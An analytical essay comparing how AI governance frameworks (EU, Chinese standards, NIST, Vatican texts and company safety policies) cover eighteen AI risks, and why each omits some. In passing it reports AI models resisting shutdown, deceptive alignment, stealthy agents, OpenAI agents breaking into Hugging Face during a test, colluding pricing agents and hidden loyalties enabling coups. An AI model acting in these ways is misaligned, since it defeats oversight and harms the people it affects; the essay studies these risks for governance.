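In November 2026, Anthropic said it had activated part of its safety policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing to develop AI that can build itself. They object to that aim, which goes further than objecting to how a policy words its thresholds for adding safeguards.

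### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google added manipulation

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023), published that December, tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and models that act on their own. The second edition (2025) removed persuasion because, OpenAI said, the framework covers only severe harms of a specific kind and persuasion doesn't fit the criteria. The company planned to address persuasion through its other rules, such as restrictions on using its products in political campaigns.

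In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this unconvincing. The Critical level in the framework's first edition described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In thezvi's view, society could not hope to cope with such a model even with advance warning, and a preparedness policy is meant to track dangers long before they arrive.

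OpenAI has a good case for dropping the lower levels, because a model that writes slightly better political advertisements does gradual harm, and a company can respond by banning the accounts that misuse it. The case for dropping the Critical level is much weaker, because a model that could talk a bank's staff or a general into almost anything would plausibly cause severe harm quickly. OpenAI could have kept that level and left ordinary propaganda to its other rules.

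Google did something similar five months later, in September 2025. It announced a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe results (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Google based the threshold on its own research into how AI manipulates people. It still calls the threshold exploratory, as Rijo notes, which suggests it isn't yet sure how to measure the danger.

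The EU's Code of Practice, which has a rule on harmful manipulation, had come out two months earlier and may also have influenced Google. Flynn and colleagues don't give the Code as a reason, so this is only a plausible guess.

The law's influence on OpenAI is much clearer. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how its practices fit with California's law and the EU Code. It sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the Code specifies. OpenAI included manipulation when it had to address the EU's criteria, though it left manipulation out of the criteria it chose itself.

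### Other changes

The first edition of Google's framework, published in May 2024 (Google DeepMind, 2024), had a separate category for autonomy. The current edition does not, though it covers some of the same risks under misalignment. Later editions expanded the coverage of misalignment. The second (Google DeepMind, 2025) added deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. The third added models that might interfere with attempts to direct, change or shut them down. The April 2026 edition added a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to act without detection and recognise its circumstances.

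That lower threshold belongs to a new class, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has so far set them only for CBRN and misalignment. The change shows that a company can lower its threshold for tracking a danger without rewriting the whole policy. Google could set such a level for a less extreme harm, such as models making vulnerable users dependent on them, but it hasn't.

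Anthropic has also removed a threshold. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, the company replaced this threshold with a checkpoint that only prompted more tests, because it had concluded that the level of ability it first had in mind didn't justify the stronger safeguards. It also added a threshold for automated AI research, which it said could outpace its ability to assess new dangers.

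The most important change in Anthropic's policy is to what the company commits to do after a model crosses a threshold. Earlier editions committed it to reducing its own risk to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace of development. It does promise to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

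GovAI, a research organisation, cautiously defends the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, saying it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises that a company won't follow in practice. It also fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both points seem right. The new policy gives outsiders more information, because Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, but fewer firm promises to hold the company to.

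### Models used inside the company

Policies that cover only released models would leave out some of the most serious dangers, since a company can use a powerful model for months before releasing it. This gap was larger in early policies than it is now.

Anthropic's risk reports can leave out internal models unless they pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than models the company has already reported on. At a minimum, the reports must cover models that carry out research autonomously on a large scale. If a model that must be covered appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that it qualifies.

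Google treats misuse differently from other dangers. If a model passes the threshold for weapons or cyberattacks, Google requires safeguards on its use only when people outside the company can use it. This assumes that employees are much less likely to misuse a model than the public is, although Google also protects the weights against theft. For automated research or misalignment, the safeguards must also cover high-risk internal use, because a misaligned model can cause harm without a malicious user. Google can continue developing the model without these safeguards.

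OpenAI's 2025 edition also covers misalignment during internal use. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch welcomes this because the previous edition had only one sentence on alignment. But AI Lab Watch considers the proposed safeguards inadequate and thinks OpenAI doesn't say how confident it must be that they work.

Events in 2026 supported that criticism. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did so during a test, not while serving customers. OpenAI responded in August with *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which sets out plans to secure its research environments and monitor more of the reasoning that models write out as they work. According to Constantin, the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power.

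Still, the companies' policies deal more directly with this stage than the EU AI Act or NIST's framework does.

### How independent graders rated the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed assessment of these policies. It scores twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

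Anthropic's policy had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere's the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are low, but the researchers were comparing a new industry with others that have had decades of practice. A company that copied the best existing policy on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve considerably just by adopting one another's practices.

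The criteria are grouped under four headings:

| Heading | Median score | Score for copying the best policy on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |

The first heading is the most relevant to omissions. It covers whether a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones, and works out how each could lead to harm. A low score can therefore result from poor analysis of a few risks or from a short list of risks, so it doesn't show how many of the eighteen risks a company has missed.

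Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. They tested for dangers already on their lists, such as CBRN and cyberattacks, but didn't describe a process for noticing others. A company that never lets testers explore a model without a fixed target is unlikely to discover that its list is too short, so a blind spot could last for years. In its current policy, Google promises to keep looking for new categories of severe risk, but it leaves the method fairly open.

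Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without measurable limits. Safeguards against loss of control were also underdeveloped, and companies tended to describe research they hoped to do, so a company may have a threshold for loss of control without knowing how to prevent it.

Stelling and colleagues also warn about companies judging the risk of their models by comparison with competitors' models. Google, for example, may consider whether similar models with few safeguards are already public, in which case releasing its own would add little risk. This reasoning can be correct for each company and still lead to worse safeguards everywhere, because each release makes the next one look less harmful.

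The scores are partly out of date because Anthropic has rewritten its policy and Google has described its process in more detail. They also measure written commitments rather than what companies do.

### Grades and the companies' defence

Stelling and colleagues note that fines under SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The grades below cover only the three main policies, not the separate documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote to meet their legal duties. None of the grades is higher than 2, because these two companies address their legal duties in those other documents and Anthropic calls its main policy voluntary.

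| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Typical grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and emotional dependence | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cyberattack | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CBRN | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI that automates AI research | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Concentration of power | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three policies score 0 on the other twelve risks: discrimination, privacy, false or harmful content, politically forbidden content, job loss, environmental harm, exploited labour, foreign control of the supply chain, military use, a degraded idea of the human person, harm to AI systems, and failures among interacting agents. Anthropic's policy scores 2 on cyberattack for protecting the company's own models.

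The companies say these policies were never meant to cover everything. Anthropic limits its policy to the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and says it addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Google likewise refers readers to its wider AI principles. A short list helps the staff who decide whether to release a model, because they can examine four dangers much more thoroughly than eighteen. A policy that treated a biased answer the same way as a biological weapon would be of little use to them.

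Companies have a good reason to leave discrimination, privacy and false content out of their frontier safety policies. These harms can be serious, but they rarely threaten global systems, and a company can deal with them through other rules without stopping a release.

This argument is less convincing for concentration of power, because a company or government that used AI to escape all outside control would surely destabilise global systems. Anthropic comes closest to covering this risk, by recommending to the industry that a developer should be able to stop even its own chief executive from using a model to cause a catastrophe. But the recommendation is about insiders who break the rules. It wouldn't apply if a company gained overwhelming power by selling excellent products, or if a government gained that power by buying them.

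Google's and Anthropic's policies also leave out harm done by military customers. Google defines misuse as harm caused by "threat actors", a term that security specialists use for criminals, terrorists and hostile states, so an air force that buys a model and uses it to choose targets would not count. Anthropic's policy mentions governments as places where a misaligned model might commit sabotage, but a model that obeyed every order from a general would cross none of the policy's thresholds, however many people died.

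Usage policies can't fill all the remaining gaps either, because they govern what customers do. They don't cover the results of a company's own decisions, such as how much electricity it uses to train a model, what its contractors pay data labellers and how much of the market it controls.

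## Which risks appear in only one kind of document, and which in none?

Three of the eighteen risks appear in only one kind of document. Only China's standards cover politically forbidden content, and only religious documents cover military use and a degraded idea of the human person. No framework covers harm to AI systems themselves.

These results depend partly on how broad the headings are. Only one institution seems at first to raise certain narrower risks, such as employers using AI to read their staff's emotions, but the headings these risks fall under appear in several documents. Of the ten apparently unique risks tested below, four have a close match elsewhere.

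### The eighteen risks compared

| Risk | EU AI Act | China | NIST | Religious documents | Company policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Privacy | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| False or harmful content | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Politically forbidden content | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Manipulation and emotional dependence | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cyberattack | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
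| CBRN | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AI that automates AI research | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Job loss | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Concentration of power | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Environmental cost | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exploited labour in the supply chain | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Foreign control of the supply chain | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Military use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
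| A degraded idea of the human person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Harm to AI systems themselves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failures among interacting AI agents | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The grades were created for this comparison and run from 0, where a document does not mention the risk, to 3, where it has enforceable provisions. A difference of one grade means little. The column for religious documents gives the higher of the two Vatican texts' grades. The column for companies gives the typical grade, so it does not show Google's 2 for manipulation or Anthropic's 1 for concentration of power.

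Only cyberattack and loss of control appear in all five columns. The Vatican's 1 for loss of control may surprise readers, since critics attacked Pope Leo for ignoring the subject. It comes from paragraph 45 of the 2025 note *Antiqua et Nova*. NIST's 2 for exploited labour comes from its advice on checking suppliers and on protecting people who see violent material during training. The EU's 1 for interacting agents comes from two lines in an appendix to the Code of Practice, where the European Commission lists collusion and conflict between AI systems as possible sources of risk. China's 2 for the same risk comes mainly from the appendix on agents in TC260's 2026 framework.

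China's four scores of 3 may be too high. They come largely from GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). In a note to its English translation of the standard, CSET says it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

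### Testing the apparent exceptions

To judge whether a risk is unique to one kind of document, it helps to check whether another document names the same harm in different words, whether a recent revision has added the risk to another document, and whether the risk appears only in a preamble, where it usually creates no duty.

| Risk | Where it seems unique | Closest match elsewhere | Still unique? |
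|---|---|---|---|
| Politically forbidden content | China | Rules on violent or hateful content | Yes |
| Foreign control of the supply chain | China | NIST on "geopolitical alignment" | No |
| Inferring emotions at work and school | EU | Chinese advice against profiling users | Yes, as a banned practice |
| Untargeted scraping of faces | EU | Chinese rules on consent | No |
| Homogenisation | NIST | Chinese warning about reused models | Yes, narrowly |
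| Idolatry | Religious documents | NIST on excessive trust | Yes |
| Transhumanism | Religious documents | Chinese concern about genetics | Yes |
| Exploited data workers | Religious documents | NIST on labour practices | No |
| Exploited miners | Religious documents | NIST on labour practices | Yes, narrowly |
| AI that automates AI research | Companies | The EU Code of Practice | No |

Politically forbidden content is the clearest example of a risk that appears in only one kind of document, the Chinese standards. Neither the European Commission nor NIST treats criticism that harms a country's image as a danger, though the Commission gives violent, hateful, radicalising and false content as examples of possible systemic risks, and NIST has an entry on violent and hateful material.

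The main text of the Chinese standard requires a test of a model's answers, graded against a list of forbidden content, so the list has force even though it is in an appendix labelled "for reference". In the same section, the Standardization Administration of China tells providers to make answers conform better to scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". A provider could easily satisfy one of these and fail the other, since an accurate answer may be unpopular.

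*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* counts the Chinese entries, but calls it censorship when companies are pressured to avoid topics such as "subverting state power". It also cautions that covering more categories isn't always good. The European Commission's examples of systemic risk include threats to freedom of expression and information, so a chatbot that refused to discuss a banned political movement could satisfy Chinese officials but worry European ones.

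Foreign control of the supply chain comes close to appearing in only one kind of document. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) calls foreign export restrictions "unilateral coercive measures". TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, published that February, requires a security assessment of the hardware and software underlying a model, in a clause missing from an earlier draft. The assessment could be meant to find tampered parts as much as unreliable suppliers, so the clause is weak evidence of concern about embargoes. NIST and Leo XIV both briefly mention dependence on other countries, so the risk isn't unique to the Chinese documents, though only they give specific advice on it.

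The two EU candidates are practices rather than harms, which makes them harder to judge. Recital 44 of the AI Act gives legislators' reasons for banning systems that infer emotions at work and school. They doubted that such systems work reliably, because people express emotions differently across cultures, and they thought employees and pupils were in a weak position to object. Most of the other frameworks also cover unfair treatment and intrusion, but none names this practice. The nearest match is TC260's advice against misusing people's queries to profile their "personal mindset", which might restrain a chatbot company but wouldn't stop a school from using cameras to detect boredom in its pupils.

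In December 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that would have required providers of humanlike chatbots to assess users' emotions and dependence on the chatbot, so that they could step in when someone was in trouble. These rules could coexist with the EU's ban on emotion recognition, which covers workplaces and schools and has a medical exception. But the two policies show that regulators can disagree about whether reading emotions is surveillance or a safeguard.

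The EU AI Act's ban on face scraping and China's GB/T 45654-2025 address much the same harm, a company taking people's data without permission, so this risk isn't confined to one kind of document. The EU bans scraping faces to build facial recognition databases. The Chinese standard covers generative AI, and requires a provider to obtain consent before it trains a model on personal information, and separate consent if the information is sensitive. It also bars the provider from collecting data from websites that have forbidden automated collection. Because the rules differ in scope, a company could break one without breaking the other.

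NIST's homogenisation entry partly matches several Chinese provisions. TC260 warns that security flaws in a foundation model will spread to other models built on it. It also warns of "information cocoons", in which personalised services keep showing people more of what they already like. The national standard requires providers to use several sources of training data for each language and each type of content. More varied data might well reduce homogenisation, but the drafters don't give that as their aim. None of these provisions describes NIST's main example, in which one flaw in a widely used model gets the same person rejected by many employers. NIST's entry therefore narrowly qualifies as a risk that appears in only one kind of document.

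Idolatry and transhumanism fairly clearly appear only in the religious documents. NIST's advice on excessive trust would help someone who follows a chatbot's bad financial advice, but not someone who prays to a chatbot and never relies on it for anything else. A secular standards body has no obvious reason to object to such prayer. The closest match for transhumanism is a passage in China's 2025 framework on scientific ethics. Sheehan and Singer summarise it as a concern that AI will make biological information more widely accessible in fields such as genetics. That concern is about who gets the information, while Leo is worried about the very wish to overcome human limits.

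The exploitation of data workers is not a risk found only in religious documents, because NIST covered it almost two years before the encyclical. The Chinese standard omits this risk, although it has detailed rules for annotators, the people who label training data. Providers must train, test and periodically retest annotators, and suspend them when necessary. The person who labels an item can't also review it. These rules protect the quality and security of the data, and none concerns pay, hours or the effects of looking at disturbing images. The risk to miners is a closer call, because only Leo names mining, but NIST's advice on labour practices in the supply chain could extend to a cobalt mine.

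AI that automates AI research began as a company concern, and only the companies have set thresholds for it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* described it as a form of misuse, in which someone could use a model to speed up AI progress to "potentially destabilizing levels" and so obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely. The EU drafters put the same ability under loss of control, so the risk no longer appears in only one kind of document. The Chinese reference is weak on the second test because TC260 mentions AI that improves itself only in the preface to its 2026 framework.

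Military use wasn't on the list of candidates, but it appears in only one column of the table and passes all three tests. The EU expressly excluded it, and none of the others has added it in a revision. The degraded idea of the human person also passes all three, though the EU's ban on social scoring addresses one of its possible consequences.

### Risks that have spread

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and loss of control would once have looked like risks that only companies covered. OpenAI's first safety policy, from December 2023, tracked both weapons knowledge and models that act on their own. NIST added an entry on CBRN in July 2024. Two months later, China's TC260 covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and AI that seizes control from people. The EU AI Act mentioned both dangers in a recital in summer 2024, and the EU's Code of Practice made them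 specified risks a year later. Only the Vatican still omits CBRN. This order doesn't prove that governments copied the companies, because the same researchers often advised both.

As recently as 2024, companies' rules for customers covered hacking much more often than autonomous AI. AIR 2024 compared 13 sets of these rules. More than ten covered attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems, but only six explicitly discussed the unsafe operation of autonomous systems.

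Chinese experts considered the 2025 change of emphasis important. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Jiang quotes Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who called the focus on human control a "major leap". Wang said the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival as well as national security and social stability.

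But the institutions don't all mean the same thing by loss of control. In the September 2025 edition of its policy, Google limited itself to scenarios in which general-purpose agents may be misaligned and "can become difficult to control". The European Commission's definition extends beyond agents and lists deception and self-replication among the possible causes. TC260 also imagines a self-aware AI competing with humanity for power. A company could have good safeguards against an agent that sabotages its code but no plan for the situation TC260 describes.

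Remedies have also spread more slowly than warnings. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found that xAI relied on safety training and written instructions to the model to prevent loss of control, but hadn't linked these measures to its own threshold. It found no public safety framework at three other companies. The table's company column covers only developers that have published a framework, so the 2 there makes the industry look more careful than it is.

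NIST described emotional entanglement with AI in July 2024, the Vatican objected to presenting AI as a person in January 2025, and TC260 warned about emotional dependence in September 2025. The EU's Code also gives public mental health as an example of what a systemic risk might threaten. The safety policies of the three main companies still have no threshold for emotional dependence, even though these companies run widely used chatbots and could measure it more easily than any government.

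### Harm to AI systems themselves

AI welfare is the risk that AI systems have, or will have, experiences or interests that people can harm. It is the only risk in the table with five zeros, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative also found it among the least-covered subjects in CSET's AGORA archive.

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues make the best-known case for including AI welfare in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). They argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or have interests of their own in the near future, and that companies should prepare before they know for certain. They don't claim that any current system is conscious. They ask companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and plan how to treat systems that might matter morally. The argument resembles the one for precautions with animals.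 Many people think it wrong to boil a crab alive if there is a fair chance that it suffers, even though they can't prove what it feels.

Anthropic has acted on a similar argument. In October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, which took effect on 12 November, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (2026). The ban is for extreme cases, and users may still lose their temper with a model, write dark fiction with it or study how it reacts. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Because this rule is for users and isn't part of the company's safety policy, it doesn't change the 0 in the table.

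Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and don't suffer, so there is nobody to protect. He also calls protecting model welfare "very dangerous" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, 2026), because he thinks a model that learns in training that its welfare matters will become very hard to control. Such a model might, for example, resist being shut down because it regards shutdown as a harm.

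Suleyman's second argument is the stronger one, because it would still matter if he were wrong about consciousness. But it is mainly an objection to what companies teach their models, and a company can have a rule against abusive users without teaching its models anything. The rule and the teaching could become harder to separate, since later models may learn about the rule from public documents. Anthropic's rule also does very little harm if its models turn out to feel nothing. More demanding measures, such as giving a model a right to refuse shutdown, would be much riskier, but the rule as Business Standard describes it includes no such measure.

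Pope Leo and Suleyman both say that AI feels neither joy nor pain, but they give no test for when a future system has begun to feel them. Without such a test, an institution that wanted to include AI welfare would struggle to write anything more specific than Long and Sebo's advice to assess and prepare.

### Failures among interacting agents

AI agents can cause harm together even if each one works well alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways this can happen. Agents can fail to coordinate even when they have the same goal, as when two delivery robots block each other in a corridor. They can conflict because they serve different owners. They can also collude, for example when competing shops' pricing agents learn to keep prices high without being told to.

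Hammond and colleagues think these problems deserve separate attention because they can arise from the way agents interact. A company that tests its pricing agent alone may see it set reasonable prices. The collusion appears only when the agent interacts with a competitor's, and both companies may be unable to test that interaction.

The EU's drafters covered the same three failures, but as tendencies of a model that might contribute to some other systemic risk. They also listed interactions with other AI systems as a source of risk. This classification is reasonable because collusion is harmful only for what it leads to, such as higher prices or an escape from human oversight. But each signatory starts with the risks of its own model, so ten companies could each find that their own agent adds very little risk without anyone examining how the ten agents interact.

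China started early on this subject and has gone furthest. In 2024 TC260 asked for better detection of risks on platforms where many AI models or systems operate together, mainly attacks on the platform that could spread to the models. The 2026 edition describes cascading failures among robots, which is closer to Hammond's concern.

People disagree about whether such failures need their own category or whether existing rules on safety, security and competition are enough, though nobody seems to argue that the failures are impossible. A separate category would at least help with testing, because someone would then be responsible for running agents from different companies together.

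### Seizure of power with AI

Concentration of power can happen gradually and legally, as when a company gains customers. A seizure of power is a deliberate attempt by a person or small group to take control of a country, or to escape the limits on power they already hold. The Vatican's 2 in the table is for concentration of power, the broader risk. Leo wants public debate about the values in AI models and stronger political control over companies, but neither would do much to stop a president or general from staging a coup.

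Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out how AI could make this easier in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed others to help them. Soldiers must follow orders, officials must run the ministries, and either can refuse. If AI systems could do most of this work, a leader would need far fewer willing people. The authors describe three dangers:

- A head of state or company could openly build AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
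- Someone could hide a secret loyalty in a system that others trust, such as one used by the army.
- A small group could have exclusive access to much more powerful AI than anyone else.

Their remedies include rules against building systems loyal to individuals, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider access to powerful capabilities. These are specific enough to include in a company policy or a government standard.

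None of the five kinds of document has provisions like these. The EU's Code lists "power-seeking" as a source of risk, but the term refers to power-seeking by the model. TC260 likewise worries about AI that tries to take control from humans. A system that obeyed a would-be dictator would pass a test for loss of control, because a person would still control it. The companies guard against thieves and terrorists, and Anthropic's advice about insiders comes closest to such a provision.

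In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually because organisations are slow to adopt new methods, however capable the models become. If they are right, the more sudden versions of this scenario are less likely, since a small group would have trouble turning better AI into control of an army or a civil service before others noticed. They also warn that restricting advanced AI to a few approved developers, to keep it from terrorists, would concentrate power. Their disagreement is about speed and remedies more than about whether a seizure of power would be harmful. Slow adoption elsewhere gives only limited reassurance, however, because an army can adopt new systems much faster than the economy as a whole if its commander insists.

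A further objection is that constitutions, courts and competition law already guard against abuses of power. But they depend partly on people who can refuse an unlawful order. If AI replaces many of those people, a law may remain in force without one of the main means of upholding it.

### Emergencies that cross borders

The last missing subject is coordination between governments and companies during an international AI emergency. Suppose an agent copies itself onto servers in six countries and begins attacking hospitals. The developer may be the only one that knows how it works, and the cloud companies that could shut it down are subject to different governments. Somebody would have to decide who may receive the warning, what information to share and who can order a shutdown.

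The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter came close to asking for this. In a statement published with the Code, they recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and, in rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect immediately. They wanted the EU's AI Office to take a much more active part in international discussions, using what it learns from company reports. These were their own recommendations to the Commission, not part of the Code, so they impose no duty to prepare a joint response.

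The other frameworks also cover parts of the problem. NIST advises organisations to plan for their own incidents. Leo asks for an international agreement on the arms race, but not an emergency procedure. According to Sheehan and Singer, China's 2025 framework calls for countries to share information about AI threats as they emerge. But they judge that its main audience is domestic and that it doesn't lay the groundwork for any specific international agreement.

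One can object that poor coordination isn't an AI risk, because it doesn't cause the emergency. In the MIT list it would fall under governance failure, a heading left out of the eighteen risks for the same reason. It may belong in a treaty instead of a safety standard or a company policy. Sharing information also has drawbacks. A warning that explains how an agent breaks into hospitals could help someone else do it, and governments may not want to reveal weaknesses to their rivals. The EU's drafters acknowledged this by asking the AI Office to keep security risks in mind when it works with other countries.

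These are good reasons to limit what governments share in an emergency, but governments still need to agree on a procedure beforehand. A framework could at least require developers to know which foreign authorities to contact, without requiring them to publish anything about the attack.

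## Why does each institution miss what it misses?

The EU AI Act leaves out military use because national security is the responsibility of the member states, which left the EU little authority to regulate it. Lack of authority doesn't explain why the Act also leaves out the working conditions of people who label training data, since the EU has passed many other laws on working conditions. The gaps in the five kinds of document probably have several causes, and six are plausible enough to test.

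| Explanation | Reasoning | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Institutions leave out what they have no authority over | Gaps match the limits of an institution's powers and change when the law does |
| Available tools | Institutions list what they can test, audit or punish | Measurable risks get detailed provisions, and diffuse ones get a mention at most |
| Self-interest | No author wants to name itself as the danger | Each list omits the harms its author might cause |
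| Political instruction | Someone in power tells the drafters what to add or remove | Lists change suddenly after an order or a change of government |
| Doctrine | Beliefs about AI and people make some dangers seem impossible or unimportant | Gaps last as long as the beliefs do |
| Participation | Drafters write down what the people in the room know and fear | Gaps match the groups that were absent |

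These causes can work together. A president who orders a standards body to drop a subject may be acting on a belief about AI, and may also change who advises the drafters. Separating the causes is still useful because they call for different remedies. Widening a mandate takes a new law, while including data labellers in a consultation may only require inviting them.

### How groups choose their dangers

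The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky begin *Risk and Culture* (1982) with the problem that nobody can know every danger, so people have to decide which ones to guard against. One of their examples is a people in Zaire who suffered from fevers, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, but singled out only infertility, bronchitis and lightning for concern.

Douglas and Wildavsky argue that such choices serve a purpose, because groups choose to worry about dangers that help hold the group together. The Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, believed that anyone who ate vegetables had to fast for twelve hours before drinking milk, or the cows would suffer. This rule made it hard to live among the neighbouring farmers, which helped the Hima remain a separate people.

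The book applies the same reasoning to the United States. As Kirkus Reviews summarises it, the book describes three kinds of group. Hierarchies, such as bureaucracies, resist change. Market individualists compete for gain. "Border" groups are voluntary associations of equals who share a moral cause and criticise the powerful. According to the theory, hierarchies worry about foreign enemies and disorder at home, while border groups worry about a corrupt outside world and irreversible damage to the planet.

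China's documents fit the description of a hierarchy well. TC260 warns about foreign embargoes, and the national standard for chatbots begins with subversion and separatism. Frontier safety policies fit badly, because the companies that write them compete fiercely for customers yet warn of global catastrophe, as border groups do. The Catholic Church is one of the world's oldest hierarchies, yet Pope Leo criticises powerful companies as a protest group might.

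The philosopher Ian Hacking, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books in 1982, admired its examples but called the theory behind them "scanty and ill-tested". He also objected that some pollution is real. Vegetables in a herder's stomach don't generally make cows sick, but industrial pollutants make people sick. Likewise, a company may list biological weapons mainly because its tests show that a model can help make them.

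The legal scholar Dan Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, explains the theory as a claim that individuals' views of risk reflect and reinforce their way of life. This version is easier to test, but in later surveys people's worldviews explained only about 5 to 10% of the variation in how they perceived risks. Those surveys didn't study institutions, which may select risks differently, but they are a reason not to expect culture alone to explain too much.

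The German sociologist Ulrich Beck was more interested in power. Beck (1986), in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the first chapter of *Risk Society*, argued that modern societies produce risks along with wealth, and that people therefore fight over who creates, defines and bears those risks. In a 2008 lecture, *World at Risk*, he used the term "relations of definition" for the rules, institutions and abilities that determine what counts as a risk. He suggested four groups of questions for studying them:

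- Who decides what is dangerous, and who is responsible for it?
- What do people know about the causes, and who can demand information from whom?
- What counts as proof?
- Who decides on compensation for the victims?

Under a frontier safety policy, the company decides which abilities are dangerous, runs most of the tests, holds most of the evidence and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The people who label violent images for its models have no say in any of this. Beck wrote that the poorest people "live in the blind spots" of a world full of risks, which describes the labellers well.

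Beck's theory explains who can define a risk better than it predicts which risks they will choose. AI companies had the power to describe their products as harmless, but they published policies about how those products might kill thousands of people. Scholars have also asked how far the theory applies outside rich countries, including in one essay in the collection *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Lübken and colleagues, 2011).

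### Objections to the six explanations

An institution's legal mandate explains what it enforces better than what it leaves out. China's content tests fit this explanation well, because a 2023 regulation already required AI output to follow core socialist values (Al-Maamari, *Between Innovation and Oversight*, 2025). But an institution can name a risk it can't control. TC260 can't lift American export restrictions, and the pope can't regulate an army, yet both wrote about these subjects. A limited mandate is therefore a good reason for a grade of 1 or 2 instead of 3, but a weaker reason for a 0.

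The tools a company has may influence which risks it covers, but worry about a risk can also lead it to develop the tools. Companies have good tests for weapons knowledge partly because they were worried about weapons and paid people to write them. If they had worried as much about emotional dependence, they might have good tests for that too. They also list loss of control, although nobody yet knows how to prevent it reliably.

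Critics most often explain these gaps by self-interest. That explanation works better in a narrow form, in which institutions name the harm they might do by accident, or through a thief or a rogue employee, but not the harm they might do by succeeding. For example, no company's policy sets a threshold for having too many customers. The simplest form, that institutions ignore the dangers they create, is false, because frontier safety policies are about dangers from the companies' own products. Anthropic even recommends that a developer should be able to stop its own chief executive from misusing a model.

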